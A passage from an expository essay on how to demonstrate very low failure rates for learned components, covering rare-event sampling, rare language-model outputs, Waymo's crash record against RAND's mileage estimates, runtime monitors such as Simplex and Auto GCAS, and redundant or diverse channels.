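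That works because the engineers already knew how the network fails. Suppose it also fails when birds cover the runway, with probability 10⁻⁸, and the engineers leave birds at their natural frequency. In 1,000 runs they would almost certainly see no birds and report a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, one-eleventh of the true figure. The estimate is still unbiased in the technical sense, because a flock would appear in about one in 100,000 such tests and make that test's estimate far too high. That doesn't help someone who runs the test once, and the close agreement among the other failures would make the wrong estimate look precise.

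### A one-in-a-billion event in nine steps

Splitting needs less advance knowledge of what causes a failure. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a controller lands a simulated aircraft in gusty wind, and a failure means leaving the runway. Engineers run 1,000 landings and note how far each aircraft strays from the centreline. They find the distance that only 100 aircraft exceed and discard the other 900. They copy those 100 until they have 1,000 again, start each copy from the moment its aircraft crossed that distance, and continue with new random gusts. Then they repeat this with a greater distance.

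If L₁, L₂ and so on are the successive distances and S is the greatest distance reached, the chance of leaving the runway is:

P(S > L₁) × P(S > L₂ | S > L₁) × … × P(S > L₉ | S > L₈)

If each factor is one in ten, nine steps give a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per step, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Over nine steps these add up to 0.081, a relative error of about 28%. So about 9,000 runs are enough to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to that accuracy. Plain random sampling would need about 12 billion runs to do the same, and three billion just to show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹.

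For an event ten times rarer, engineers need one more step and slightly more runs in each step to keep the overall error the same. The total number of runs therefore grows as the square of the number of steps, or as (log 1/p)², where p is the probability of the event.

| Failure probability | Runs with plain sampling | Runs with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12 million | 4,000 |
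| 10⁻⁹ | 12 billion | 9,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 trillion | 16,000 |

The cost exponent a is about 0.25 for the step from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ and about 0.09 from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰, so it approaches zero instead of staying at 1. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) derives the same growth with the square of the logarithm. The idealised case assumes the runs in each step are independent. In practice, copies of the same landing start out identical, so engineers need more runs or must let the copies diverge before continuing.

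Splitting also requires a score that rises on the way to a failure. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) calls choosing the levels one of the method's main practical difficulties. Distance from the centreline is a good score if aircraft drift off the runway gradually. It is useless if the controller works perfectly until a counter overflows and then turns sharply left, because the aircraft furthest from the centreline before the overflow are no closer to that failure than the rest.

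Learned components have an advantage here because a network usually calculates a continuous score for each answer, so testers can see the right answer's lead shrink before the network makes a mistake. Testers can also calculate gradients, which show how to change each input value to shrink that lead fastest. Hand-written code full of yes-or-no conditions often provides neither scores nor gradients. But a network's scores aren't guaranteed to give a warning. The networks built from 3-SAT puzzles show that a single bad input can be hidden among an enormous number of harmless ones.

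### Driving tests with more dangerous traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to test driverless cars. They trained the other cars in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in sharply, when these were most likely to cause a crash. They then weighted each crash by how likely those manoeuvres were in recorded human driving.

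Training is difficult because most moments on the road are uneventful, so a manoeuvre rarely affects whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues kept only the safety-critical moments in the training data. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car's software perceived.

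Feng and colleagues report that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the result. With that speedup, the same amount of testing can check for three to five more nines of reliability. However, the speedup is relative to ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic, and the method is unbiased only with respect to the simulation's model of human driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the weights will be wrong, and running more simulated miles will not correct them.

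### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers can test these methods on text they generate from a distribution they define, so they know the input distribution exactly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small models with one, two and four layers. They generated random text from eight distributions and asked how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular rare token. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running about 4.3 billion samples for each model and distribution. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the tokens even once.

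Two of the methods used importance sampling. One followed gradients to find input tokens that made the target more likely, and the other took a random walk through whole texts, favouring those that raised the target's score. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), split the numbers inside the model just before its output into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 runs into about four billion artificial ones without searching for such texts, assuming the two parts were independent.

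All of these beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a 10⁻⁹ event. More seriously, the methods often estimated zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a developer testing for an unknown failure wouldn't have.

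Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to this adjustment and replace the scoring rule with one that can handle zeros. They also apply splitting to the numbers inside the model, which can change in small continuous steps, instead of to the text. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and almost tied with it on the two-layer model.

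QLD could win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to estimate too high. The rule Wu and Hilton used penalizes reporting a tenth of the true probability nearly five times as heavily as reporting ten times the true probability. That may be sensible for a safety test, but it means the ranking of methods depends partly on the chosen penalty. Parulekar and Liu also acknowledge that splitting is unbiased only for the distribution they fitted to the model's internal numbers, which may differ from the real one.

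When testers can't make a failure happen, they can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a harmful output, then uses the highest of those probabilities to predict what a much larger number of queries will produce in service. The forecasts worked for behaviours that never crossed the chosen threshold during the tests, but a log-normal curve fitted to the same kind of data badly underestimated how often those behaviours would occur. Small errors in the shape of a tail can greatly change a forecast, because probabilities there can fall very quickly. On a normal curve, a value is about 290 times less likely to exceed six standard deviations than five.

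These results are still far from a safety claim about a large model. Wu and Hilton used tiny models, each input token was independent of the others, and the "failure" was a single token. They note that a harmful act by a real system would probably involve a long series of outputs. They also describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where no search can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of how often that output occurs, so methods that don't need an example of the failure may be worth developing even though they did worse in this experiment.

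### Errors in the simulator

Learned components can be easy to test in a simulator. Testers can run a network quickly on many processors at once, restart it from any state, and use its gradients to help find failures. The simulator also supplies correct labels, because it records where it places each pedestrian. Retraining is less of a setback, because a developer could repeat a 9,000-run test for every version.

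Simulation errors limit these savings. Rare-event methods multiply probabilities, so they also multiply errors. If the simulator makes each of the nine landing steps 20% too unlikely, the final estimate will be less than a seventh of the true value. A statistical error of 28% is much smaller, and more runs would reduce only that error.

Failures that the simulator leaves out are a bigger problem. Suppose rare-event search puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the only evidence about omitted conditions is a million hours of real operation without a failure. By the 3/p law, that evidence supports a claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The overall claim can't be much stronger than that, however many hours are simulated, unless engineers have another reason to believe the simulator is complete.

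Near misses can help to check the simulator on events common enough to appear in real data. If the simulator is right, about 10,000 of 100,000 real landings should pass the first distance in the splitting example, 1,000 the second, 100 the third and ten the fourth. If the real counts agree, engineers have good evidence for the first three steps and a little for the fourth. They still depend on the simulator for the last five, where the aircraft behaves in ways nobody has recorded. If the counts disagree, engineers have found an error in the simulator without waiting for an accident.

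Written software has the same problem, since engineers also test flight controllers in simulators. But a controller may read only airspeed, altitude and a few other numbers, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well. A camera network reads every pixel, and it may react to a flaw in the simulated fog that no human tester would notice. For this kind of component, testers can do far more simulated runs, but they have less reason to believe the results will hold on a real runway.

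## Driverless cars as a test of the testing law

Testing on real roads avoids simulator errors, but showing that the failure rate is below p per mile takes about 3/p miles without a failure. Driverless taxis are now among the few systems built on learned components that have been used on that scale in a job where failures can kill people.

### What RAND expected in 2016

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They took their target from US statistics for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. They calculated that a fleet of 100 driverless cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

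The table shows the miles that different claims would take at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the better car has an 80% chance of passing. A car only 5% safer than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles to show that it is safer.

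Kalra and Paddock called even these results optimistic. They had assumed that the human death rate was known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and that the car's failure rate stayed constant. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and recommended simulation, other kinds of testing and pilot studies. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

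### What happened on the road

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo (2026), they drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million in early July. That pace is over 200 million miles a year, about nine times that of RAND's hypothetical fleet.

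Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

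The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Allowing for errors in the figures for human drivers would widen them.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must send to federal regulators, and the human rates from police records and state mileage data for the same places, vehicle types and road types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower than the human rate for crashes with an injury (95% interval 87–99%) and 91% lower for those with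 an airbag deployment (76–98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a separate analysis of the federal crash reports of all driverless-car companies from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Chance variation in 64 crashes gives an interval of roughly 59–75% for the 68% figure. The judgement about what people would report adds some uncertainty that is harder to measure.

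The two studies found similar results for injuries, but their results for San Francisco differ more. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo's latest figures show 90% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures measure different things, since most police-reported crashes injure nobody. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the neighbourhoods its cars use most, which may explain some of the gap.

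Paddock's remark about 10 million miles turned out to be too pessimistic for injuries. At the rates in Waymo's data, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 7, a difference far too large to be due to chance. RAND's arithmetic was sound, but its example was a car 20% better than human drivers, and an 82% reduction takes much less driving to detect.

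Serious injuries were the next outcome to become measurable. Human drivers where Waymo operates are in about 21 crashes that cause serious injury or death per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the national death rate. By the 3/p law, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a driverless car has a lower rate.

### Three fatal crashes

By 28 August 2026, Waymo's cars had been in three fatal collisions, none judged to be Waymo's fault, according to Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). The first was a high-speed crash between several vehicles in San Francisco, which the law firm DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data* dates to 19 January 2025. The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then struck the rider and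 drove off (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025).

The third was in Dallas in August 2026. In CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, police say an SUV hit a man in the road and knocked him into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo says that its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that he struck its left rear. The total may have risen since. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes a crash in Phoenix in November 2026 that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

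Only the first two fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the national death rate of 1.09. But with so few events, the data show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 2.3, about twice the national figure. With no fatal crashes, the bound would have been 1.1. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers that we don't know, which is still correct for deaths. Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a separate claim about deaths.

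This comparison is partly unfair to Waymo. The national rate counts one death in a collision between two human drivers against the miles of both cars, but a death in a collision with a Waymo counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. Leaving out crashes that other people caused would bring Waymo's count to zero, but human drivers are also in many fatal crashes they didn't cause, so a fair comparison would have to leave those out of the human rate too.

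Prior confidence in the car wouldn't have resolved the question either. In the conservative Bayesian calculation, an assessor who was already 90% confident in the car still needed 69 million miles without a fatality, and the San Francisco crash happened before Waymo had driven 57 million.

Serious injuries have fallen by 95%, but Waymo's three most serious crashes are too few to show whether it prevents deaths equally well. Waymo's city figures imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were around San Francisco, so the two fatal crashes are probably among them.

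Waymo has tried to estimate its effect on traffic deaths by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of crashes that kill people now, but they can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

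### The next nine

Waymo has had three fatal crashes, so it would need about 710 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 200 million miles a year, it would reach that total in late 2028 if it had no more fatal crashes. Showing a rate ten times lower than the human rate would take 2.75 billion miles without a fatal crash, or about 14 years at that pace. Showing a rate a hundred times lower would take well over a century.

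If Waymo doubled its annual mileage every year, each further nine would take a little over three years, because doubling for that long multiplies the mileage by ten. Each nine would still require ten times as many miles as the one before (a cost exponent of 1), but it would take the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's rule. Waymo couldn't keep doubling for long, since Americans drive only about 3 trillion miles a year.

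Other drivers may stop the rate from falling that far. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. Better software could prevent some of these crashes, but a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. To measure another nine of reliability, researchers may have to count only the crashes that Waymo caused, and someone would have to decide who caused each one.

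### Many versions of the software

Waymo's record covers many versions of its software, but the 3/p law assumes a single version. Waymo replies that dividing the miles between versions would weaken the statistics, and that studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but a passenger deciding whether to ride tomorrow needs to know about the current version.

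Some evidence suggests that recent versions are no worse. By March 2026, Waymo had reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected, also a reduction of 82%. Subtracting the March totals from the June ones leaves about 28 crashes in three months, when human drivers would have had about 160. That is a reduction of roughly 83%, subject to rounding and any revisions to the data.

If one software version runs for a month, or about 17 million miles, without a serious crash, that is just enough to show that it causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. The same month can show only that its death rate is below 16 times the national rate. A bad update would also reach many cars at once, so failures may come in clusters that could not be predicted from the fleet's earlier record.

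### Which streets, and which human drivers

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for location but not for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also counts only crashes in which its car made contact with something, because police records leave out human-driven vehicles that made no contact.

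These rules are sensible, but they can exclude crashes that Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI describes one near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This happened on a freeway and apparently nothing touched the Waymo, so either rule would exclude the crash from the comparison.

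The choice of human benchmark affects the size of the reduction more than its direction. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars would still have 66% fewer injury crashes than humans at the Phoenix rate. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than newer human-driven ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

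Waymo supplies its own mileage, and no law requires it to. The 82% reduction in injury crashes would disappear only if the true mileage were less than a fifth of what Waymo claims, which seems very unlikely. The larger problem is that other companies publish no comparable figures. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival, but couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. So Waymo's results are little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are.

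Critics also point to city totals. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo is not in the Vision Zero toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That is a rise of 0.4%, though the article gives 2.6%. Waymo's figures imply about 500 fewer injury crashes in the whole Bay Area since its service began. An effect of that size, spread over several years, could easily be hidden by other changes in traffic.

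### Why disengagements can't fill the gap

Before driverless miles were plentiful, people often judged progress by disengagements, when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. The models disagreed at first. After correcting each for its past errors, Zhao and colleagues estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. A road death happens about once in 92 million miles, so predicting deaths from this trend would mean extrapolating by about four nines, a factor of roughly 10,000.

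Zhao and colleagues later explained why relying on such a prediction would be unsafe even if the models had forecast disengagements well. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes they miss a real danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, they may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements can become rarer partly because drivers are supervising less carefully. A company that regulators judge by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce them without improving the car.

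The latest update may also be an exception to the trend, and the model can't detect a bad update until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues still think these models are useful for planning tests. A model might also supply the prior confidence for a Bayesian calculation, but only if about 99% of the predictions it made with 99% confidence had proved right, which few researchers have checked.

### Who paid for the evidence

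RAND's 100 hypothetical cars would have driven for 12.5 years solely to produce evidence. Waymo got most of its miles from a taxi service, so passengers paid for part of the test. There seems to be no reliable public figure for Waymo's total spending, so this example uses an invented loss of $2 per mile. At that rate, the first 275 million miles would cost $550 million. Demonstrating one more nine of reliability would take ten times as many miles and cost $5.5 billion. If fares covered the cost of each mile, the extra evidence would be free, but it would still take ten times as many miles.

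The physical risk fell on the public, including pedestrians and other drivers who had not agreed to take part. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen that pilot studies might be needed before widespread use, and wanted developers, insurers, government and consumers to share the liability. Waymo had other evidence before it removed the drivers, including simulation and a formal safety case, but none of it could establish a death rate.

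A stricter p requires more test miles but doesn't put more people at risk, because a car that fails at exactly rate p would have about three failures in 3/p miles. For a taxi, that might mean three fatal crashes before anyone could be confident that the car was too dangerous. For an airliner's flight controller, it would mean three lost aircraft, which is why regulators want most of their evidence before the first passenger flight.

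## Surrounding a learned component with simpler checks

Unlike Waymo, the makers of an airliner can't collect their evidence while carrying paying passengers. One proposal is to accept that a learned component will sometimes fail and add a runtime monitor, a small conventional program that overrides the component when it leaves safe limits. Engineers can review the monitor line by line or prove it correct, so the learned component may need only as much reliability as testing can demonstrate.

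### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to get the features of the first and the safety of the second (Crenshaw 2008). *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

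Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres a second, using a camera, and the simple controller can only brake to a stop. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network calculates a steering command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, heading and speed from other sensors, and calculates where the command would take it by the next check.
3. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still stop the aircraft on the pavement from there.
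4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller brakes.

If the brakes slow the aircraft from 10 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, plus the metre it travels before the monitor's next check. At 5 degrees off course, it drifts about 2.3 metres sideways over that distance. The monitor can therefore let the network steer until the outer wheel is 2.3 metres from the edge. It doesn't check whether the network interpreted the image correctly, so a larger network doesn't need a longer monitor program.

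Engineers normally prove in advance that the simple controller is safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops that requirement and relies on further checks during operation.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitored neural network for taxiing, based on a standard for unmanned aircraft. According to Assured Autonomy, a website about the project, the monitor intervened and kept the system safe when engineers simulated a defect in the network. This demonstration shows that the monitor can work, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

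### An override with a service record

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The system overrides a human pilot, who, like a neural network, cannot be verified line by line. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, explains that the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict a crash, and then flies an avoidance manoeuvre. Air Combat Command describes a case in which a student pilot had passed out and was less than four seconds from death when the F-16 rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

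Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of deaths in crashes where a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that these crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so even at 98% about a quarter of all F-16 pilot deaths would remain. A monitor prevents only the kinds of accident it checks for, so the developers built a separate system for mid-air collisions.

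### Fourteen units that often fail

Engineers can also add redundant units that each do the whole job. If two units fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. Jones combines this rule with the power law for cost to find the cheapest number of units, N. To reach an overall failure probability of F, each unit may fail with probability F^(1/N), so the total cost is:

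C = N C₀ (F₀/F^(1/N))ᵃ

The logarithm of this cost is ln N − (a/N) ln F plus a constant. Cost is lowest where the slope is zero:

1/N + (a ln F)/N² = 0, so N = −a ln F

Each unit then fails with probability e^(−1/a). For a = 1 and F = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 14 units that each fail 37% of the time. Under the same power law, a single unit that reached 10⁻⁶ would cost about 27,000 times as much as all 14 together. Each further nine of reliability would take only 2.3 more units, so the cost exponent would fall towards zero.

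This result assumes that one working unit is enough. That is true of a shut-down system where any unit can stop the reactor, but units that steer an aircraft have to vote. A majority vote of 15 of these units on a yes-or-no question would be wrong about 14% of the time, even if the units failed independently.

Jones warns that up to a tenth of a new design's failures may come from causes that affect every unit. If a tenth did, the 14 units would all fail together at least 3.7% of the time, about 37,000 times the target of 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, each unit would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 uses. Two such units would cost a fifth as much as one unit that met the target alone. That ratio would be the same at every level of reliability, so cost would still rise in proportion to the required reliability, with an exponent of 1.

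### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, in the hope that the programs won't share faults the way identical copies do. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which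 eight programs failed.

One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed the same 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed even one test in common. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 0 degrees, not only when it is 180 degrees.

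Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures on the hard inputs are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in 1,000,000 that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting still had a considerable average benefit in this experiment. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that, on average across all possible groups of three, two or more programs failed on about 37 tests per million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. That is a 19-fold improvement for roughly three times the programming cost, or a cost exponent of about 0.37. However, one bad program caused half of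 all individual failures, so a team whose program was already good would gain less. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other problems.

It is also hard to show how much a particular system gains. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If the failures were independent, the system would fail about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the programs actually failed together 10⁻⁷ times per hour, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then claim a failure rate about 300 times too low.

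The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with N-version programming again. But lower cost doesn't make the versions' failures independent, and if one model writes every version, it may repeat its mistakes.

Separately trained networks probably also tend to fail together. Two runway networks are likely to do so if neither was trained on snow, or if both use a camera with a dirty lens. Using different data and sensors should help, but engineers still need about 3/p trials to show that the probability of a joint failure is below p.

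### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. The idea came from Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system is too complex for anyone to claim it has no faults, but the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have none.

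For the complex channel, A, they use the probability F_A that it fails on a demand. For the simple channel, B, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does. The pair therefore fails only if A fails and B is imperfect:

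P(both fail) ≤ F_A × P(B is imperfect)

A hard input makes A more likely to fail, and it could make B more likely to fail too if B is imperfect. But the input doesn't affect whether B is imperfect, so A's failure on a given demand and B's imperfection are independent.

If F_A is 10⁻⁴ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many failure-free trials the complex channel needs for 95% confidence, taking the figure for the monitor as given.

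| Target for the pair | No monitor | Monitor with 1% chance of imperfection | Monitor with 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 30 million | 3 million |

A given monitor reduces the required testing by the same factor at every reliability target, so the exponent stays at 1. The exponent falls only if engineers can cheaply make the monitor more likely to be perfect as the target gets stricter.

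Littlewood and Rushby think thorough verification could justify a probability of imperfection between 1% and 0.01%, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such figures. To support the 1% figure with 95% confidence, a track record would need 299 similar monitors, all flawless. The assessor's doubts about the two channels also add up, so 95% confidence in the figure for A and 90% in the figure for B give only 85% confidence in their product.

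Both channels could also depend on the same misunderstanding of what is dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for such common causes and suggest a value of 10⁻⁵, the limit recommended for UK civil nuclear systems. This raises the bound in the example from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel cannot bring it below 10⁻⁵. The term is deliberately large because it also covers any link between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to that link in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* and consider a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

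Littlewood and Rushby think that good design can make shared causes of failure much rarer for monitors on aircraft, but they also describe a design that failed to do so. In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft had selected the one with the better health rating, but that computer couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

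### When a monitor restores the conventional cost curve

Aircraft guidelines already allow a level C program with a level A monitor to meet the requirements for a level A system. At the midpoints of the Eurocontrol chart, a 10,000-line program at level C with a 500-line monitor at level A would take about 430 days of work, compared with about 1,330 for the same size program at level A. Also proving the monitor correct might cost about $200,000 at seL4's cost per line.

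A network could replace the level C program if regulators accepted test results for it. Showing that it fails dangerously less than once in 10⁵ hours would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. The monitor would then have to reduce the failure rate another 10,000-fold to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. That requires a probability of imperfection of 0.01%, the most optimistic figure in Littlewood and Rushby's range. If assessors accept that figure, this last reduction costs about as much as it does for written software.

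This works only if the system has a safe state to go to and the monitor can detect danger without the network's abilities. The taxiing aircraft meets both conditions, because it can stop and other sensors can locate it on a map. In Burns and Littlewood's design, however, this simpler channel needs spare computing power. It runs only the critical code and makes limited use of the processor's advanced features, so that engineers can prove it always finishes on time, but the running times they can prove may be much longer than any they observe.

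A driverless car meets the second condition only in part. A simple program can use a laser scanner to detect something solid 20 metres ahead, but it can't predict that a child behind a parked van is about to run out. A monitor that has to recognise children needs its own perception system, and then neither channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA combines a learned driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack", according to NVIDIA, which supplies both. NVIDIA says the safety stack handles perception as well as planning. The stack may make the car safer, but it is too complex for Littlewood and Rushby's bound to apply. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* offers a partial solution for taxiing aircraft. It works out what the perception network must do for the whole system to stay safe, which a monitor can then check. A wrong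 but plausible answer from the network might still pass.

The first condition fails when stopping is dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and the Waymo that stopped on US 101 contributed to a serious crash. In such cases the fallback controller has to keep flying or driving, so it may need many of the abilities of the component it replaces.

### The cost of false alarms

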